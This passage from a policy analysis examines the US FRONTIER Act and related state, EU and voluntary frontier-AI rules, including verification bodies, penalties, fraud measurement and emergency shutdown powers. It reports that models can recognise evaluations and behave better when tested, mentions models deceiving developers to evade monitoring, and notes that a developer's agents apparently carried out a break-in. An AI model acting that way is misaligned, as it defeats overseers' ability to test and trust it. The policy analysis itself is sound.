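The bill applies its test to each model separately. Suppose five developers each offer four models, and each model brings $5 billion a year in benefits and carries a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from each is $1 billion a year, so all twenty pass. Together they create about a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, twenty times the 1 in 1,000 ceiling in the earlier example.

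All twenty models could pass the bill's test even if their combined expected loss exceeded their combined benefits. A supporter of the bill could add up the developers' figures and find $100 billion in benefits against an expected loss of $20 billion. That sum is correct if benefits and risks both simply add up, but rival models do much the same work for the same customers. If each developer measures its benefits against a world without AI, the twenty figures overlap, and the true total might be only $15 billion, which is less than the expected loss.

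Counting only the benefits that a model adds to those already available would solve this problem but favor established developers, whose products would stay on the market while newcomers struggled to enter. The twentieth model might add just $500 million in benefits and fail, although it was no more dangerous than the nineteen before it.

Some people would reject a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe whatever the benefits. A government can make that choice by capping the total risk from all models, but not by comparing benefits and risks model by model, because the permitted total then grows with every useful model that developers release.

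Under the bill, the government would have much of the information it needs to add up the risk. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive assessments of the largest developers and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. The Under Secretary would also report to Congress each year on "critical safety incidents". *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm. These three include theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, so the yearly count would include near misses.

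However, the bill does not require the Under Secretary to estimate the combined risk or act on it. Congress could add that duty fairly easily, because the bill already requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and review them every year. An amendment could set a national ceiling on the combined risk and require the Under Secretary to tighten those requirements whenever the estimate came too close to it.

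### Three tiers of developer

The bill places heavier duties on larger companies, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months. They also include affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid a tier by splitting itself up.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
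| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

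An auditor checks each year whether a developer has substantially complied with its own framework. If the framework promises one day of testing before each release, a developer that tests for one day passes. The IVO, a private body with a government licence, instead assesses whether one day of testing is enough.

An assessment would work like this:

1. The Under Secretary licenses an IVO after approving its methods and confirming that it is independent of the AI industry.
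2. A very large developer hires the IVO and gives it access to the records, staff and systems it needs.
3. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and the Under Secretary, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
4. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do.
5. Within another seven days, the IVO states whether those actions are adequate.
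6. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

The bill does not directly require a developer to meet the standard that the IVO applies. A developer breaks the law if it fails to hire an IVO or respond to its report, but no clause forbids it from releasing a model that the IVO has found inadequate. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules might fill the gap. The government could also issue an emergency order if a catastrophe were imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before that point.

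Congress would hold the IVO more directly responsible for outcomes than the developer, which would mainly have to follow a procedure. An IVO could lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The scheme would also take years to start. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, yet leaves the Under Secretary to write most of the rules. Those rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, but very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first available one is licensed. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the first licence followed a year later, the IVO requirement would start in March 2029. Developers would probably have replaced their current models several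 times by then.

### Regulatory markets and what they need to measure

The IVO idea goes back to Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

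Clark and Hadfield hoped that private regulators could attract technical staff and investment that governments lack. A government would also have fewer bodies to supervise than if it regulated every company itself. Companies may choose the most lenient regulator, however, so the arrangement depends on the government being able to tell when a regulator's methods aren't working.

Their worked example is attacks that fool the AI systems in commercial drones, for which a suitable measure is easy to imagine. The government could allow one crash from such attacks per 100,000 flight-hours. A regulator whose clients fly 2 million hours a year would then be allowed 20 crashes. If its clients had 40, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the government could withdraw the regulator's licence without knowing anything about its methods.

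Fraud limits could work similarly, though the figures would be rougher. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C were allowed 5 units of fraud in total, about 4.2 of them for A and B. A private regulator supervising A and B could take on the 4.2 units as a joint limit and ask B to make more of the cuts, since B can make them at lower cost. Because it would have seen inside both companies, it could divide the cuts better than officials who have to rely on what developers tell them. But a regulator with only two or three clients could exceed its limit because of one unusual case.

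There is no such record for catastrophes, so the government would have to judge an IVO by its predictions about smaller events. Suppose an IVO predicts that 2 per cent of attempts to misuse a client's model will get past the safeguards. Government testers then make 200 attempts without warning, and 10 succeed instead of the expected 4. If the prediction were right, 10 or more would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The test would be good evidence that the IVO was too optimistic about something it claimed to understand, though it would not measure the chance of a catastrophe.

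The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary much less to measure. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods for deciding whether a model met the Act's standard, although Fathom praises the Act for setting "one public standard". If one IVO put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01 per cent and another at 1 per cent, the first could pass a model that the second would fail. A developer that could guess these estimates would hire the IVO with the lower one.

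Clark and Hadfield wanted elected governments to decide how much risk to accept and private bodies to decide how to achieve it. Under the bill, the private bodies (IVOs) would also make much of the decision about how much risk to accept. The Under Secretary could limit this by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments, for example by requiring every IVO to use the same baseline for benefits and the same cost for each kind of disaster. The IVOs would still disagree about probability, but the public could see where they disagreed.

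California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, took a voluntary approach to the same idea. Developers certified by a licensed private body would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The incentive would be strongest for companies that expected to be sued, so a developer that thought courts would seldom connect its model to an injury would have little reason to pay for certification.

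### State, European and voluntary rules

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Outcome named, and acceptable level | What developers do | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Catastrophe in a single incident; a model's benefits must outweigh its risk | Publish and follow a plan; undergo audits and, for the largest, IVO assessment | Management-based, plus an outcome test that the IVO applies |
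| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nearly the same kinds of catastrophe; the developer sets the level | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents | Management-based |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Bill | Injury and property damage; the licensed body sets the level | Seek certification if they wish | Voluntary, with a legal incentive |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large-scale harm; the developer sets the level | Publish and follow a plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Management-based |
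| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Severe harm from frontier models | Follow duties closely related to the FRONTIER Act's | Mainly management-based |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Duties began in August 2025 | Systemic risks across the EU; the developer sets the level and justifies it | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Mainly management-based |
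| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Safety in general; no level | Have internal and external auditors assess safety | Voluntary |

Much of the FRONTIER Act's wording comes from California's SB 53, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Those figures define how severe an event must be for the law to treat it as catastrophic, but they don't limit how likely such an event may be. A developer must explain in its plan which thresholds it uses, but California has not set them. One company could therefore plan around a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and another around 1 in 100,000, and both could comply.

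New York came closer to limiting the risk itself. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that moved the law towards California's and removed the prohibition. The prohibition would have placed a duty on each developer that courts could enforce, though they would have had very little guidance in deciding what "unreasonable" meant.

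Illinois then passed SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state laws that the federal bill would override.

The EU's rules come closest to naming a collective outcome. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The harm doesn't have to come from a single incident, so gradual damage to public debate across Europe could count.

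Even so, each provider assesses the risks from its own models. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for them to define measurable risk tiers, include a safety margin and justify the level of risk they accept. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. The Code thus obliges developers to respect a limit they choose themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act, the American bill, provides a public standard without obliging them to meet it.

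The White House accord has neither a limit nor a penalty. President Trump signed it in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord could be useful if it gives auditors experience before a law requires audits. But commitments matter most when they become expensive, and a company can leave the accord at that point.

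### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under most of these laws, whether a developer is regulated depends first on how much computing power was used to build its model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for basing regulation on characteristics of the company instead. A law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, and impose duties that apply to the company's work as a whole.

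There are good reasons to regulate developers rather than individual models. A rule tied to training compute may soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Many risks also arise from how a company operates, such as how it protects its weights from theft or uses unreleased models in its own research. A spending threshold exempts small companies from rules written for large ones. Company-wide duties fit a national ceiling better than limits on each model do.

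A narrower bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill apparently would not have covered that attack, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act does cover risks from internal use.

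The main weakness of company-based regulation is that a small company can build a dangerous model. It might do so for a fraction of the original developer's cost by copying a larger rival's methods or starting from an open-weight model. Under the weakest-link rule, a misuser will look for this company. If it were too small for the strictest tier, IVOs could improve every other developer's safeguards without making the country any safer from misuse.

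A company's size is a better guide to the risk of accidents and theft. A company with many researchers and powerful unreleased models has more that it could lose control of and more worth stealing. A sensible law would therefore base its heaviest organisational duties on company size, and apply a minimum standard of safeguards to any model that passes a capability test, whoever made it.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches but leaves two gaps. Each of its higher tiers requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an IVO. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed a developer to train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the present threshold, Congress would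 have to pass a new law to cover it.

### How good developers' own plans are

The value of a law like SB 53 depends on the safety frameworks that companies write. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to manage them.

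Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development. The companies also lacked a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. Other evaluators might choose or weigh the criteria differently, and a framework with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as safe. Companies can also revise their frameworks at any time. But the omissions are a serious problem for a law that relies on these frameworks. If a framework doesn't state a tolerable level of risk, an auditor checking compliance with it can't determine that the risk is too high.

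Such a law may reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises to test every month whether its models can help people make biological weapons, and another promises to test for this "as appropriate". If both test eight times in a year, only the first has broken its promise. Its lawyers will probably recommend a less specific plan for the next year.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. A regulator could use this result much as the EPA uses the cleanest plants, by requiring every developer to match what at least one competitor already does. No developer could easily call an individual practice impossible, though adopting all of them at once might be a heavy burden. As with hazardous air pollutants, copying the best performers would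 still leave much undone, because a company that did so would miss nearly half the marks.

### Flexible plans or federal minimum standards

The case for flexible plans is that regulators can know little in advance. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so trying to "write the perfect rules" and fix them in law will fail. Developers know their own models best. If the law required one testing method, they would keep using it even after finding a better one, and any flaw in that method would affect every company's tests.

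The case for minimum standards is strongest when harm depends on the least careful developer, because that developer will also write an inadequate plan. Common standards also make plans comparable. An official can't add up five developers' risks if one reports a yearly probability, another calls its risk "moderate" and a third compares itself with its competitors.

These arguments can be partly reconciled. A minimum standard could require every plan to include a numerical limit on yearly risk, an estimate against a common baseline and a capability level at which development stops, while letting developers choose their own tests and safeguards. The FRONTIER Act allows something like this, because the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and can update them by regulation. But the bill doesn't require plans to include any numbers, and an Under Secretary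 who favoured self-policing could write requirements that most existing plans already meet.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would have the government examine models itself. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it in November with the Republican Mike Lawler. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which is a firmer duty than any an IVO can impose. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace this review. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release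 the model anyway, so an understaffed agency might let dangerous models through.

### Whether states may ask for more

As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, and could pass laws to protect children.

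Industry groups want a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would override only a narrow group of them that apply to a handful of very large companies.

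On the same panel, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia said states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

A national ceiling on catastrophic risk works better with a federal minimum standard that states can exceed than with a federal law that bars stricter state rules. If federal law limited each developer to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and Illinois set the limit at 1 in 20,000, a developer that met the Illinois limit would meet both. It would be unlikely to train a separate model for one state, so people elsewhere would be safer too. Stricter state limits would add to the margin of safety without disrupting how the national total is divided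 among developers. Schruers's objection is stronger when states require different things, such as two incompatible reports on the same incident, but Congress could address that by setting a common format.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would set a federal floor, leaving in place state laws that are more protective. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

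The original bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed six sponsors in September and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees in July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

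Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That should help a stricter version, and AP expects some Republican support for new rules. But AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

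## Checking compliance and correcting a missed target

Once duties are in force, officials have to check whether developers are meeting them. They have to check the national fraud figure separately, because fraud can rise even when every developer obeys the law.

### What officials can measure

The chimney instruments in the American acid rain programme set a high standard for checking compliance. They take readings at least every 15 minutes, all year round, at the plant's expense. If an instrument breaks, the plant must fill the gap with a deliberately high estimate. The more data the plant loses, the higher the estimates become, so owners repair their instruments quickly.

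AI regulators have no method as complete, but they can combine several partial ones. The intervals below for audits, assessments and incident reports come from the FRONTIER Act.

| Method | What it measures | How often | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney instruments | Almost every ton a plant emits | Every 15 minutes | The plant |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold, on chosen tasks | Before release and after major changes | The developer, or taxpayers if officials do the testing |
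| Compliance audit | Whether a developer followed its own plan | Yearly | The developer |
| IVO assessment | Whether the safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | The developer |
| Incident reports | Failures that somebody notices | Within 72 hours of discovery | The developer, with officials reviewing the reports |
| Sampling of conversations | Roughly how much misuse gets through | Continuously, if the law requires it | The developer |

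For fraud, the closest equivalent to measuring emissions with an instrument in a chimney is sampling conversations. Suppose a developer is allowed to fulfil up to 300,000 fraudulent requests a year, and its customers hold 10 billion conversations with its model in that time. At the limit, 3 in every 100,000 conversations would be fraudulent. A random sample of 1 million would contain about 30 of them, but chance alone could put the count anywhere from 19 to 41, too wide a range to prove a breach. A sample of 10 million would contain about 300, give or take 34.

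Nobody can read 10 million conversations, so the developer would need software to pick out the suspicious ones. If the software wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 100,000, it would add about 100 false alarms to the 300 real cases. Staff could read all 400 and discard the false ones. To estimate how much fraud the software missed, an auditor could plant known scams in the sample. If the software caught 80 per cent of them, the auditor would divide the final count by 0.8.

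Customers may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations. The developer could review the conversations on its own systems and give the regulator only the totals, with an auditor checking the method. The acid rain rule for broken instruments would also be worth copying. Under a similar rule, a developer that lost a month of records would have to assume a high rate of fraud for that month. Sampling doesn't work for open-weight models, because their publishers have no conversations to sample.

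### Products that behave better under test

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. One clue was the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

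The official test missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and they published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion. The EU began requiring emissions tests on real roads in 2017.

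Researchers and developers reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced AI models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some models' written reasoning refers to being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so a good result may overstate how safely a model will behave with customers.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests. An AI model may learn in training to behave differently when tested without anyone at the company intending it, so a law that punished only deliberate deception would miss most cases. It would be better to treat a gap between test results and ordinary behaviour as a defect the developer must fix, whatever caused it.

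The gap can be large. The failure rate that testers measure is

*m* = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

Here *q* is the share of tests the model recognises, *t* is how often its safeguards fail in those tests, and *u* is how often they fail in ordinary use. If the model recognises 80 per cent of tests, and its safeguards fail 1 per cent of the time in those tests and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, testers measure a failure rate of 2.8 per cent. The rate for customers is 10 per cent, more than three times as high.

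Testers can measure *u* more directly by using ordinary customer accounts without warning the developer, or by replaying real requests with the personal details removed. Both methods suit fraud, because fraudulent requests are common and look much like any others. They are less useful for biological weapons, because real attempts are very rare and testers have to invent scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. Researchers can also look for internal signs that a model recognises a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This method is promising, but too new for a regulator to rely on alone.

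### Verifiers who depend on the companies they judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay the people who check them. A developer could not make its yearly auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write separate conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

Even a verifier on a fixed fee wants to keep the contract. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would have to hire an IVO. If three IVOs shared five clients, losing one client would cost an IVO at least half of its income.

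Good evidence for a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on several hundred plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

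Congress could copy this by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on the largest developers. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Random assignment would weaken the competition that Clark and Hadfield hoped would improve private regulation, because an IVO with better methods could not win more clients. That loss seems small because the market has only five clients.

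The bill would also protect an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty for careless work would therefore be the loss of its licence. Probably nobody would do this work under unlimited liability, because one mistake could bankrupt them, but Congress could cap damages instead of removing nearly all liability.

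Qualified verifiers are also scarce. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. If each assessment needed 20 specialists, five developers would need 100, not counting smaller companies. The bill would let IVOs subcontract specialised work and would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are. These reports would not add verifiers, but part of a levy on developers could pay for training and for salaries that compete with those developers offer.

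Verifiers also need to see how a company works before a model is finished. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often contract outside evaluators to test only final products, although some of the risk arises during development. It cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An auditor who only checks that the paperwork is complete could miss similar behavior at an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to staff and systems, but it would also let developers restrict the auditors' note-taking and copying. IVOs would have to disclose any significant limits on their access.

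### Whether the penalties are large enough

The bill's maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a single violation that lasts a year. A company that only just qualified as a very large developer might have annual revenue of about $1.7 billion, and the $365 million penalty would be about a fifth of that. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.7 per cent.

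A fine deters a company only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the violation

Suppose a developer skips a month of required testing and makes an extra $200 million by releasing its model early. The maximum fine for one violation over 30 days is $30 million, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of detection is 1 in 4, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to make the violation unprofitable on average.

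Fines linked to revenue solve much of this problem. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act would also let the US Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, which may worry a large company more than a fine would. State attorneys general who opted in could sue too, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on an administration that favours self-policing.

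However, very large fines can discourage honesty. A company that expects to pay $1.5 billion for admitting a mistake may stop looking for mistakes. The regulator could keep fines low for developers that find and report their own violations promptly, and reserve the largest fines for those that conceal them.

### When every developer complies and the country still misses

Even with honest verifiers and large fines, a country could still miss its target. In the earlier example, the country wants to cut AI-enabled fraud to £1 billion a year. Officials expect £500 million from three developers' models and £400 million from sources the law doesn't cover, and keep £100 million as a safety margin. Suppose they require each model to fulfil at most 1 per cent of the fraudulent requests it receives, because testers can easily check a percentage.

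At the end of the year, all three developers report that they met the limit, but fraud has cost the country £1.2 billion, £300 million more than planned. Officials should first repeat their survey of the public, in case victims are merely reporting more fraud. If the rise is real, at least one of the figures on the right-hand side of the earlier formula for fraud losses, *L* = *v* × *n* × *r* + *U*, must have been wrong.

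| Cause | Planned | Actual | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the average loss per fulfilled request (*v*) | £1,000 | £1,100 | £50 million |
| Growth in use, counted in fraudulent requests (*n*) | 50 million | 60 million | £110 million |
| Uncovered sources (*U*) | £400 million | £500 million | £100 million |
| Evasion, which raises the share of requests fulfilled (*r*) | 1% | 1.06% | £40 million |

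Each cause needs a different remedy. If officials only tightened the limits until the total returned to £1 billion, developers would have to cut the fraud counted against those limits by 29 per cent, even though a third of the overrun came from other sources.

The estimated cost of a fulfilled request may be wrong, and investigators can check it by tracing a new sample of fraud cases. If the cost turns out to be £1,100, the regulator has to cut the developers' shares by about 9 per cent. It should have the power to do this itself, because the legislature has already chosen the target and only the estimate has changed.

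**Growth in use.** The law can tighten the limit automatically. The three developers' share of the target allows 500,000 fulfilled requests at the planned loss, so the permitted rate would be

*r* = 500,000 ÷ *n*

With 60 million fraudulent requests, the limit falls from 1 per cent to 0.83 per cent. The regulator could recalculate the limit every quarter without writing a new rule, much as the EU's carbon reserve withholds allowances when there is a surplus. Developers would gain by reporting a low *n*, so auditors would need to check it. The regulator should also apply the formula to each developer separately, or a company with a stable business would face a stricter limit because a competitor grew.

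**Uncovered sources.** Only the legislature can widen the law's coverage, for example to smaller developers or to companies that rent out computers running open-weight models, and that may take a year or more. In the meantime, the government can help fraud victims and the people who stop fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's banks splitting the cost. Reimbursement only shifts the loss from the victim to the banks, but it gives both banks a reason to stop further fraudulent payments.

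Evasion may also explain a missed target. Criminals may have split their scams into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, so that developers honestly undercounted them. Or a developer may have chosen a definition of fraud that lowered its count. Stricter limits would not stop uncounted requests, and they would punish honest developers for a competitor's deliberate undercounting. The regulator needs a common definition of fraud, unannounced tests, and penalties for developers that manipulate their counts.

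A law could set a timetable for all this:

1. By 31 March, an independent statistics office publishes the previous year's losses.
2. By 30 June, the regulator publishes its diagnosis and proposes new limits.
3. By 31 December, a named minister presents the legislature with any changes to the law's coverage and explains the miss.
4. On 1 January, the new limits take effect.

Someone also has to hold the government to its obligations. American air law imposes sanctions on states that fail to produce the required plans. In Britain, the environmental law group ClientEarth sued over illegal levels of nitrogen dioxide, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ordered ministers to write a new plan by the end of the year. A court can order a minister to publish a diagnosis that is six months overdue, even though it can't order fraud to fall.

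### Acting before a catastrophe

For a concentrated risk, the government has to correct the scheme in response to near misses instead of yearly figures. It should decide in advance which near misses will lead to action, because a developer with a profitable model can always argue that a particular incident was a fluke.

The national ceiling can help set these triggers. With the earlier ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the earlier assumption that 1 near miss in 100 would turn into a catastrophe, a country at its ceiling would have one near miss every ten years on average. It would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one in any year, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of two or more. A single near miss would therefore justify an investigation and an extra assessment of the developer. Two in a year would be strong evidence that the country was above its ceiling, and the regulator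 could halt new releases of similar models until developers had fixed the cause.

These triggers are only as reliable as that assumption. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, a country at its ceiling would average one near miss a year, and two in a year would not be unusual. A cautious government would start with the stricter assumption and relax it as investigators learned how close each incident had come to disaster.

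Triggers also depend on people reporting near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The FRONTIER Act would let developers and members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it doesn't guarantee developers any leniency.

Its 72-hour deadline also starts only when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July, but the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A developer can meet the deadline and still report too late, so duties to monitor agents while they run may matter more than a shorter deadline.

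Three American proposals would let the government stop a model in an emergency.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Who would alert the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When a catastrophic risk is "present or impending" | IVOs, within 72 hours, and developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | Companies, within 15 days |
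| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When a near-term risk exceeds $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | Outside evaluators, within 72 hours |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there were no time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

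The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill's 15-day reporting period seems too long for a system that can attack another company over a weekend.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before acting against a developer. This would protect a company from an official who wanted to punish it for political reasons, but the judge might need days to understand the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary act at once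 and have a judge review the order within a week.

Suspending a model by mistake is expensive but bearable. If a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits, a 45-day suspension costs about $600 million, or less if customers can switch to another model. The suspension is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.06 percentage points.

The larger problem is that the FRONTIER Act requires a risk to be "imminent" to justify an order. Two near misses might show that a developer's yearly risk was 1 in 100, far above any sensible limit, but its lawyers could argue that no catastrophe was imminent. Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a risk was too high but not imminent, the government would have to rely on whatever rules the Under Secretary wrote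 about corrective action. Congress could fill this gap with a slower power to suspend new releases, based on near misses and failed tests.

Emergency orders also work only on copies that somebody controls. An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. But a developer could obey it completely while people abroad kept running weights they had already downloaded.

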